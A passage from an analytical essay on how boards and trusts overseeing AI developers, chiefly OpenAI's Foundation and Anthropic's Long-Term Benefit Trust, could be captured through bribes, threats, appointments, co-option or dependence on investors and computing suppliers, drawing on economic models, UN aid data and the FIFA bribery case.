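The scheme works for a committee of any size and under any rule short of unanimity. On a council of five where three votes release a model, a company would make the offer to at least four members, so that none of them was pivotal. The vote would then be 4–1 or 5–0, so a lopsided result is no evidence that members decided freely. If a release needed all five votes, every vote would be pivotal and the company would owe five full payments.

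Capturing a committee almost for free requires several conditions. Most importantly, the briber must be able to see how each member voted, or it cannot tell whose vote was pivotal. Members must believe that it would pay the large sum promised for a pivotal vote, although it plans never to owe that sum. They must care about the outcome but not about how they vote, and they must be unable to make binding agreements with one another. The briber must also have no rival, although Dal Bó notes that nearly free capture can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

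The price rises when these conditions fail. If votes are secret, or the briber can make only simple offers such as a fixed payment for a yes vote, the briber must fully compensate a bare majority, which comes to $20,000 for the three neighbours. Conscience also raises the price. If voting yes caused each neighbour guilt or lost reputation as bad as losing $1,000, whatever the outcome, the developer would have to spend about $3,000.

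Anyone seems unlikely to offer a trustee such an explicit contract, but a cruder tactic needs no contract. The buyer only has to make each member believe that the others have already agreed. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects her own vote to change little, and will sell it for less. A chief executive who told each council member separately that the others were content with a release would be relying on the same reasoning, and would not have to pay anyone.

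### Threats

An official can turn down a bribe and be no worse off, but may be harmed for defying a threat. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who want re-election and whom pressure groups can harass. They always choose good policies when there is no harassment, but when groups can harass them, even honest and able politicians adopt bad policies in some circumstances. Choosing members for their integrity therefore protects a committee better against bribes than against threats.

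Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, put the two methods together. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", is the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. Let *w* be what the official earns from the post, *c* the cost to them of a corrupt act (in conscience and legal risk), *b* the bribe and *p* the punishment for refusing. The official gives in if

*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*, which simplifies to *b* ≥ *c* − *p*.

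A credible threat reduces the bribe a captor must pay by the amount of harm threatened. Suppose a committee member values her seat at 100 and would lose 30 by voting corruptly. Without a threat, the captor must pay her 30, which leaves her with 100, the same as if nobody had approached her. With a credible threat of 20, a bribe of 10 is enough, because she ends up with 80 whether she accepts (100 + 10 − 30) or refuses (100 − 20). Threats are also economical because the captor has to carry them out only against people who refuse.

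Because of the loss of 20, anyone who could earn between 80 and 100 elsewhere now declines a seat they would have taken before. In the model, people's outside earnings reflect their ability, so the seat goes to someone less able. Giving officials control over more valuable decisions can make this worse, because it draws in groups that previously had too little to gain. A council that could halt a product worth billions of dollars would be an obvious target. However, people probably join such a council for reasons other than pay, so the model may overstate how many a threat would put off.

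Dal Bó and colleagues illustrate the model with cases that show threats can work, but not how often they do. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

Lawsuits and smear campaigns are threats too, and an AI overseer is more likely to face them. During Argentina's financial crisis, banks found it easy to sue their regulators. Mario Blejer, the president of the central bank, asked for legal immunity for its leaders, partly because he was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to its board. He resigned after Congress refused.

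A captor can also threaten a whole committee over its decision, without knowing who voted which way. OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 by threatening to leave. A secret ballot would not have protected the directors, because the staff would have left no matter which directors had voted to hold firm. The same walkout can also put pressure on five directors or fifty, whereas a briber has to find something to offer each one. This kind of threat is the common shock in the arithmetic above.

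### Aid to members of the Security Council

People who sell votes rarely disclose what they receive, but governments publish their foreign aid. Five of the 15 members of the UN Security Council are permanent and have a veto. The other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. A resolution needs nine votes.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the US aid that developing countries received while on and off the council between 1946 and 2001, allowing for differences between countries and changes over time. Aid rose by about 59% when a country had a seat, but this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

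The timing of the aid is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the years with the least coverage and almost 170% more in the years with the most. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis. The extra aid also began in the year a country was elected and mostly disappeared after its term ended. It averaged about $16 million a year, rising to $45 million in the years with the most coverage.

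This pattern is hard to explain unless the United States was paying for influence. It is unclear whether the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and governments seldom put a resolution to a vote before they know the result.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected every member's vote on 2,530 UN Security Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42% more US aid than they otherwise would have, while those that broke with it even once received no increase. Loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where the United States has great influence, rose by about 51% for the loyal members, although for the World Bank the difference between loyal and disloyal members was not statistically significant.

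The United States gave friendly governments direct aid, while less friendly ones got loans through the two lenders, which American voters were less likely to notice. It cut its aid to Ecuador, which served on the Security Council in 1991–92 under a president critical of Washington, but World Bank lending to the country rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. Dreher and colleagues controlled for each country's general alignment with the United States, but they accept that something else could have caused both the votes and the money.

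None of this looks like pivotal bribery, because the payments were large and went to countries whose votes seldom decide anything. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each temporary member less than 0.2% of the council's voting power, against 19.6% for each permanent one. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the United States was paying for unanimity, because a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. An AI company could have a similar reason to win over members whose votes it did not need, since a 5–0 approval would reassure investors and regulators more than a 3–2 one.

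The United States used threats as well. It cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

### FIFA's vote of December 2010

FIFA, the governing body of world football, is a closer comparison because the voters on its executive committee were individuals who could keep any money paid for their votes. According to the US Department of Justice's charges against an American member, *United States of America against Charles Blazer*, the committee had a president and 23 members appointed by continental confederations, and typically chose World Cup hosts by secret ballot. On 2 December 2010, the committee gave the 2018 tournament to Russia and the 2022 tournament to Qatar.

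A US indictment made public in 2020 alleges that the committee's three South American members, Ricardo Teixeira, Nicolás Leoz and an unnamed official, took bribes "in exchange for their votes" for Qatar, as SABC News reported. It also alleges that Jack Warner of Trinidad and Tobago received $5 million to vote for Russia, sent through ten shell companies, according to The Independent.

Qatar beat the United States 14–8 in the final round of the vote to host the 2022 World Cup, according to Inquirer Sports' *US prosecutors allege bribes in 2018, 2022 World Cup votes*. If the three South Americans had voted for the United States, the result would have been 11–11. The alleged bribes could therefore have turned a tie into a win, but nobody can say how the earlier rounds would have gone without them.

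All three of the accused in the Qatar vote came from one confederation, which is a reason to doubt that each member's risk of being corrupted is independent of the others'. In the same indictment, the US Department of Justice alleges that sports-marketing executives paid annual bribes to high-ranking officials of that confederation, including Teixeira, at various times between 2005 and 2015. Two Fox executives allegedly used the loyalty gained through these bribes to get confidential information about bidding for World Cup broadcasting rights. People who pay an official every year can later ask for favours that nobody had in mind when the payments began.

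The secret ballot did not deter bribers. According to the charges against Blazer, Morocco's bid committee bribed a FIFA official for his vote on the host of the 1998 World Cup. France won. Because the ballot was secret, Morocco had no sure way to check how the official had voted, and it may have paid for a vote it did not get.

An indictment is an accusation, and no court has ruled on whether bribes decided the 2022 vote. Part of the wider case has also weakened, as by May 2026 the US government had moved to drop charges against one of the Fox executives, Hernan Lopez, and a marketing company, Full Play. In a letter to the court, FIFA (2026) agreed with the government that dropping the charges would have no direct effect on other defendants' convictions.

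### What an AI company could offer a council

As at FIFA, a decision by an AI council could be worth far more to the bidder than to any voter. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from a release could pay each of five members $10 million and spend only 5% of its gain. It would not need pivotal bribes, which depend on whether a member's vote is decisive. Even if a secret ballot forced the company to pay full price, buying the votes might still be profitable.

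It would also be hard to hide votes from the company. Five people who meet regularly and rely on its staff soon learn one another's views, and a unanimous result reveals every vote. Dal Bó points out that if a briber can find out how members voted in a secret ballot, publishing the votes is better, because the public then knows as much as the briber.

The published evidence about AI developers contains no case of anyone paying an overseer for a vote. The Security Council figures can't be used to estimate the price of a trustee's vote, because they describe lawful transfers between governments, whereas a trustee who took money for a vote would risk prosecution and damage to their professional reputation. In Dal Bó's model, votes are expensive to buy because of such personal risks, but the risk to reputation depends on outsiders learning how each member voted.

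The sponsor of a Security Council resolution needs nine countries to vote yes, but an AI company can release a model unless its oversight council votes to stop it. In the earlier example of a council split two against two, the company therefore does not need Chen, the fifth member, to vote for release. If she abstains, or says she needs another month to study the failed test, the halt gets only two of the three votes it requires and the release goes ahead.

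## Who appoints and removes the overseers

A company that chooses the members of its own oversight council can appoint people who already agree with it and will vote its way in good conscience, so it doesn't need to bribe them. An appointment is lawful and lasts for the member's whole term, whereas a briber has to pay again for each decision and risks prosecution every time.

The power to remove members can also replace a bribe. The committee member in the silver-or-lead example would lose 30 by voting corruptly, but her seat is worth 100 to her. If the company can take the seat away, she gives in without any payment. Nobody has to threaten her aloud if she knows who decides on her reappointment.

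How quickly an oversight body can be captured depends on how long its members serve and how easily they can be removed. On a council of five where one term ends each year, a company that names every successor needs three years to fill a majority of the seats, but if it can also dismiss members at will, it can replace a majority in a single meeting.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

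Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple measure of how far a chief executive has filled a board:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

The measure runs from 0 to 1. The reasoning is that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect whoever is on it. The average was 0.47 in a sample of large, medium and small listed American companies between 1996 and 2010.

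Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in co-option weakened this link by about two-thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more. The higher pay did not appear to be compensation for taking more risk, because it depended no more on the company's performance than other executives' pay did, and in some tests it depended less. Their companies also spent more on physical assets, which fits an old suspicion that executives like to run bigger organisations than shareholders need.

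Whether directors were independent in the usual sense of having no job at the company explained little of this, and when they joined mattered more. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office, about 35% of the average board, were associated with tougher supervision, while those who joined afterwards behaved much like insiders.

Co-option may not itself protect chief executives from dismissal, since strong ones may be both good at filling boards and hard to fire. Coles and colleagues tested this using a 2002 change in stock-exchange rules, which required most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors, so their co-option rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's standing, and most of the results held. Their measure of dismissal is crude, because it counts any chief executive who left before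 the age of 60 as forced out, which must include some who left by choice.

Later research is divided on whether co-option harms companies. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) found that co-opted boards adopt more rules that make takeovers harder, and give managers higher pay while the company performs poorly. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links them to more innovation, because managers who don't fear for their jobs can take risks. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes the same split. Some researchers see a weak link between pay and performance as a sensible way to encourage invention, while others see it as a sign of loyalty to the chief executive. Even the more favourable view is not reassuring when the overseer's task is to stop dangerous releases, because both camps agree that a co-opted board is slower to fire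 its chief executive, and the risks an AI developer takes fall partly on people outside the company.

### OpenAI's board by this measure

Five of the six directors on OpenAI's board in November 2023, including Sam Altman, were already on it when he became chief executive in 2019. The sixth, Helen Toner, joined in 2021.

| Board | Members | Joined after Altman became chief executive | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
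| OpenAI, November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's for-profit company, late 2026 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

The figures for 2026 are based on the eight people on the Foundation's board at the end of 2025 and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, assuming no other changes. Of these nine, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were directors before 2019. As long as both remain, a board of seven to ten members scores between 0.71 and 0.80, so a few other arrivals or departures would make little difference.

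OpenAI's board therefore went from scoring far below the average for listed companies to scoring far above it, mostly because all five directors other than D'Angelo left in November 2023 and only Altman has returned. The earlier, low-scoring board fired its chief executive, as Coles and colleagues would predict.

The individual directors fit the theory badly, though. Toner, the only one who joined while Altman was chief executive, seems to have been the most willing to see the company destroyed rather than take him back. Greg Brockman, who was on the board before Altman became chief executive, resigned from the company in protest at the firing. The measure would have wrongly predicted that Toner would side with Altman and that Brockman would not.

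Co-option also rises the longer a chief executive stays, whatever the chief executive does, because directors retire and others replace them. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's years in office could explain, and found similar results. That correction needs data on many companies, so nobody can make it for OpenAI alone.

Anthropic shows another weakness of the score, which uses directors' arrival dates as a proxy for the chief executive's influence over appointments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, co-founded the company, so no director could have joined before him. In early October 2026, four of the six directors had joined after him, which gives a score of 0.67. But Anthropic's trust, which he does not formally control, had chosen three of those four. For an AI developer, the rules about who appoints and removes each director are better evidence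 of the chief executive's influence.

### OpenAI's rules since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop the change, since both states supervise charities. They allowed it on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the conditions OpenAI agreed to with California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day, lists Delaware's conditions.

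Under the main condition, the Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint and remove directors of the company, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. This right does not depend on how many shares the Foundation owns. It owns 26%, Stokel-Walker reports, but an investor that bought the other 74% still couldn't elect a director. The Foundation itself has no shareholders, and its directors fill vacancies on their own board.

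The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is part of the Foundation's board and so is outside the company's chain of command. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano are now those two directors, although Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

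Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* lists conditions that protect the arrangement from quiet changes. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its own governance rights, which gives them time to object. Its directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so every quarter. If OpenAI breaks the conditions, the attorneys general can go to court.

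Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. It considers the most important to be a rule that company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would also have to weigh shareholders' interests. The rule will matter most in disputes over what counts as a safety decision. Whether to release a model that failed one test is plainly a safety decision, but directors could call a cut in testing time a scheduling decision, which would let them consider profit.

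### One group of people on two boards

Most of the Foundation's directors (seven of nine, on the membership assumed above) also sit on the board of the company they oversee. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes five votes. Kolter and Christiano, the two who are not on the company's board, would need three more votes from that director's colleagues there, who have probably already heard and approved the plan in dispute.

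Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing is a partial counterexample, since the nonprofit's board tried to do so but failed. That board had much weaker ties to investors than the present one. Ellen Aprill, quoted earlier, worries that directors on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards will find the company's profits dazzling.

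Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, accepted the overlap as long as two directors, one of them the safety committee's chair, stayed off the company's board.

The overlap also has a practical benefit. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its plans early and can question managers in person. The old board complained that it learned of important events from outsiders, and a Foundation board with no seats at the company could end up in the same position. This is a good reason for Foundation directors to attend the meetings, but a weaker reason for them to vote on both boards, because an observer such as Christiano can hear the same discussions. If five more directors became observers, the Foundation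 would lose little information, and most of its directors would have no part in the company's decisions. The company would then have to find other people for its own board.

Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that OpenAI does not fill its seats only with people who will approve its plans. He researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He once worked at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he said the figures expressed his beliefs and were not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor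 a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

A chief executive who wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose someone who says this in public. But Christiano has only one of the board's nine votes, and a majority that felt safe could tolerate a sceptic and benefit from his reputation. His appointment makes it more likely that someone will argue for a halt, but how the other eight would vote is unknown.

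### Anthropic's rules after the listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors bought about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each, and the sale closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out how the shares would divide power in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept the same structure.

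There are five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, and the founders and others personally | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
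| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When the company filed in October, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

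Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence has probably faded, since Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. But a self-electing body can keep its founders' outlook for a long time, because its members choose their own successors.

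Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects instead that the trust seems to him designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four built a career in it. The trustees therefore depend heavily on others to judge whether a director understands the risks, though this is not evidence of capture.

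The trust's power is also limited to choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring even the board to decide on a dangerous release. A named committee at OpenAI may halt a model, while Anthropic's trust would have to elect directors who were willing to stop one, or replace those who weren't.

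The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They control more than half of the general votes. They can give away most of their shares without losing that control, and sales of new shares don't dilute it.

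The founders' voting share has two weak points. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. It also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggered terms make a quick takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would become the strongest power in the company once the founders had left.

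Managers also have a say in nominations. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The trust is a safeguard against investors, but its power has allowed the company to give an executive a formal role in finding directors. The trust can still elect its own choices.

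### Who can overrule or amend the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust, it admitted that shareholders could override it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The designers called this a failsafe that protected shareholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful and the trust gained experience.

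Critics thought the failsafe might leave the trust powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders could also enforce the trust agreement, though the public description was vague about how. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the trust was well protected against changes to the company's charter, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

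The charter in force just before the listing supports that distinction. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published on 7 October, found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. But loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might have limited which directors the trust could choose.

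The listing introduced a different override. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This fits the September report in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that employees would get special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. The prospectus limits the staff shares to "certain limited matters", and its cover states that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The staff vote therefore limits the trust's control of the board without giving employees a general power to elect directors.

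Whether the older shareholder override survived the listing is unconfirmed. The charter before the listing did not contain one, and a clause in the trust agreement could have continued unchanged or been replaced by the new staff vote. If the override did survive, the founders' share has probably changed who benefits from it. If amending the trust takes 75% of general votes, for example, outside investors can no longer do it alone, because they have at most 49.9%. The founders start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 points, or about half of the outside investors' votes. The override was written to protect investors from the trustees, but it would then mainly benefit the founders. Investors would have more power under a rule that counted each class of share separately, or counted shares by their economic value.

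Ordinary amendments are hard because, according to Stokel-Walker, any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share to pass to someone else. If it did, KSL reports, directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions. But those are the loose duties that any benefit corporation's directors owe, and the new holder would choose who interprets them.

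### The shortest route to a majority

These rules show how each likely captor could change a majority of the overseers. The table assumes simple majorities among the Foundation's nine directors and among the trustees.

| Would-be captor | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An investor | No route by voting; must win over five Foundation directors | At most three of seven directors by voting, and only if the founders split or their share lapses; a fourth needs the trust |
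| The founders | No special votes; must win over the same five | Three directors by right; a fourth needs the trustees, or staff support for overruling them |
| The chief executive | His own vote and four others on the Foundation's board | Three other founders for three directors, then the trustees or the staff |

Investors have the least direct route to influencing the board at both companies, and they lost control of a seat when Anthropic listed. According to loops, holders of preferred shares, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors before the listing. The founders' share now decides that seat and two others. Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Its special shares also carry no ordinary votes. An investor who wanted to influence either board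 would do better to use money or computing power than shares.

An investor who relies on votes has the best chance if Anthropic's founders split. The founders' 50.1% would then follow the public's preferences, so a bloc with more than half of the public's votes could elect all three directors outside the trust's control. The bloc would still be one director short of a majority. Dario Amodei would have some advantage in such a contest because, Rijo reports, he votes the shares of two charities.

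At OpenAI, five of the Foundation's nine directors can replace the company's whole board. They can presumably also change who sits on the Safety and Security Committee, since boards normally appoint their own committees. Altman is one of the nine, so he needs four allies. He cannot appoint them himself, and the rules give him no more say than any other director. But a chief executive can suggest candidates whenever a seat falls vacant, and in 2023 Altman discussed names for the new board with Microsoft before he got his job back. With two vacancies a year, a chief executive whose suggestions the board always accepted could fill five seats in three years. The attorneys general would have no clear ground to object, as long as two directors, including the committee's chair, stayed off the company's board.

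Before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a shorter route to outvoting the trust's directors, one that required no appointments. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the other shareholders. The charter of the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors if he had persuaded his sister and the investors' director to vote with him. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat, and there is no sign that anyone exploited the gap. But a body with a one-seat majority loses it whenever it is slow to fill a vacancy, and a captor could cause that delay by dragging out the search for a candidate.

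When all seven board seats are filled, three trustees can control the board by choosing four directors. The same three could decline to re-elect a fourth trustee at the end of the year and pick a replacement who agreed with them. One-year terms give trustees little protection from one another, although neither the founders nor investors decide whether they are re-elected.

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust both choose their own successors, which makes them hard to capture but also hard to recover once captured. Suppose a body has a 2% chance of being captured each year. If outsiders could restore it at the next annual election, it would be in the wrong hands for about one year in fifty. If the captured majority instead picks all later members, the chance that the body is captured by the end of ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and it keeps rising. If the Foundation were captured,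 the attorneys general could sue OpenAI for breaking specific conditions, but they could not choose new directors for it by themselves. At Anthropic, shareholders could remove captured trustees if their override clause still exists, but the founders could use the same clause to remove honest ones.

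## Dependence on investors and computing suppliers

An investor who can't elect any directors may still be able to block an AI developer's plans, because the developer will need the investor's next payment or computers. If the investor refuses and no one else provides what the developer needs before its money runs out, the directors keep their formal power but can no longer carry out their decisions.

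### Months of cash

How often a financier gets the chance to refuse depends on how long the company's money lasts:

months of cash = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Suppose a developer has $600 million and spends $100 million a month more than it earns. Its money lasts six months, so it must ask investors for more about twice a year, and each time they can refuse. With $2.4 billion, it would have to ask only once every two years.

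Halting a release makes the developer more dependent on investors. If the halted model would have brought in $50 million a month, the monthly gap between spending and income grows from $100 million to $150 million, and the developer's $600 million lasts four months instead of six. The developer then needs new money sooner, so an investor who dislikes the halt has an earlier chance to refuse it, despite having done nothing to cause the shortfall.

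The calculation overstates an investor's power if others are eager to take its place, or if refusing would ruin its earlier investment. It understates a computing supplier's power, because few companies can supply enough AI chips and switching between them takes time. But a supplier with a long contract can't simply switch off the machines, so its power depends on the contract's conditions and when the contract lets it leave.

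OpenAI could choose among suppliers in its early years. It used Amazon's cloud until 2016, then moved to Microsoft's, partly because Altman disliked Amazon's terms. When Microsoft found a 2017 request for 10,000 servers too expensive, OpenAI went to Google, according to GeekWire. In August 2017, OpenAI's software beat an elite video-game player. Ilya Sutskever testified that this win led the founders to realise they would "need a big computer" and to discuss for-profit ways of paying for it.

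Whether OpenAI could have avoided this dependence is disputed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that commercial products needed computing power, but said that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her view would mean that OpenAI chose to depend on a large investor, while Sutskever's would mean that a charity that refused such money would have had to give up building the most advanced systems.

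### Microsoft's rights, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, also gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of outside partners who together had made more than half of all outside partners' contributions. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions on its own.

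GeekWire's list of decisions doesn't include dismissing the chief executive, and neither GeekWire nor Piedmont Exedra's report of Satya Nadella's testimony mentions a right to withdraw if Altman was replaced. Microsoft offered jobs to the staff in November 2023, which doesn't suggest that it had such a right. But the exhibits are only a partial record, and the full 2019 contract could contain such a clause.

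The deal capped investors' returns to protect the nonprofit's mission. In July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and probably not "terribly constraining".

While negotiating Microsoft's next investment in February 2021, Altman told the company that he was happy to move a long way from the proposed terms and wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The two companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion that March and did not disclose it until January 2023.

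Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023. By then its licence was exclusive, although OpenAI could still sell its own technology. The three deals also let Microsoft place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number that could later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. At OpenAI's size in November 2023, the higher limit would have been about 77 people, enough to give Microsoft a better view of daily work than the part-time directors had.

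The clearest evidence that Microsoft's money influenced OpenAI's priorities comes from 2022. Mira Murati wrote in her notes that year that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. This evidence is second-hand, however, and Altman may have already wanted more revenue and used Microsoft's demand to argue for it.

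Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, so it could bargain hard but could not easily withdraw. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and so was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He had written in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

### The conditions behind the 2025 restructuring

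Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which it did in October 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion.

OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. This strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, since Microsoft could make OpenAI lose the new money just by delaying. The two state attorneys general also had bargaining power, which they used to obtain the governance conditions described earlier.

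Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed over how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation presumably suited Microsoft, because its claim had a fixed ceiling and would be a larger share of a less valuable company. They agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which fell to 27% after SoftBank invested. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the deal, the 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested.

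OpenAI gained some independence in exchange. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. By May 2026 the companies had also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

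The restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit with 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's share, and the right to appoint the company's directors. It also removed the caps on investors' returns. If OpenAI had become enormously profitable under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received everything above those caps.

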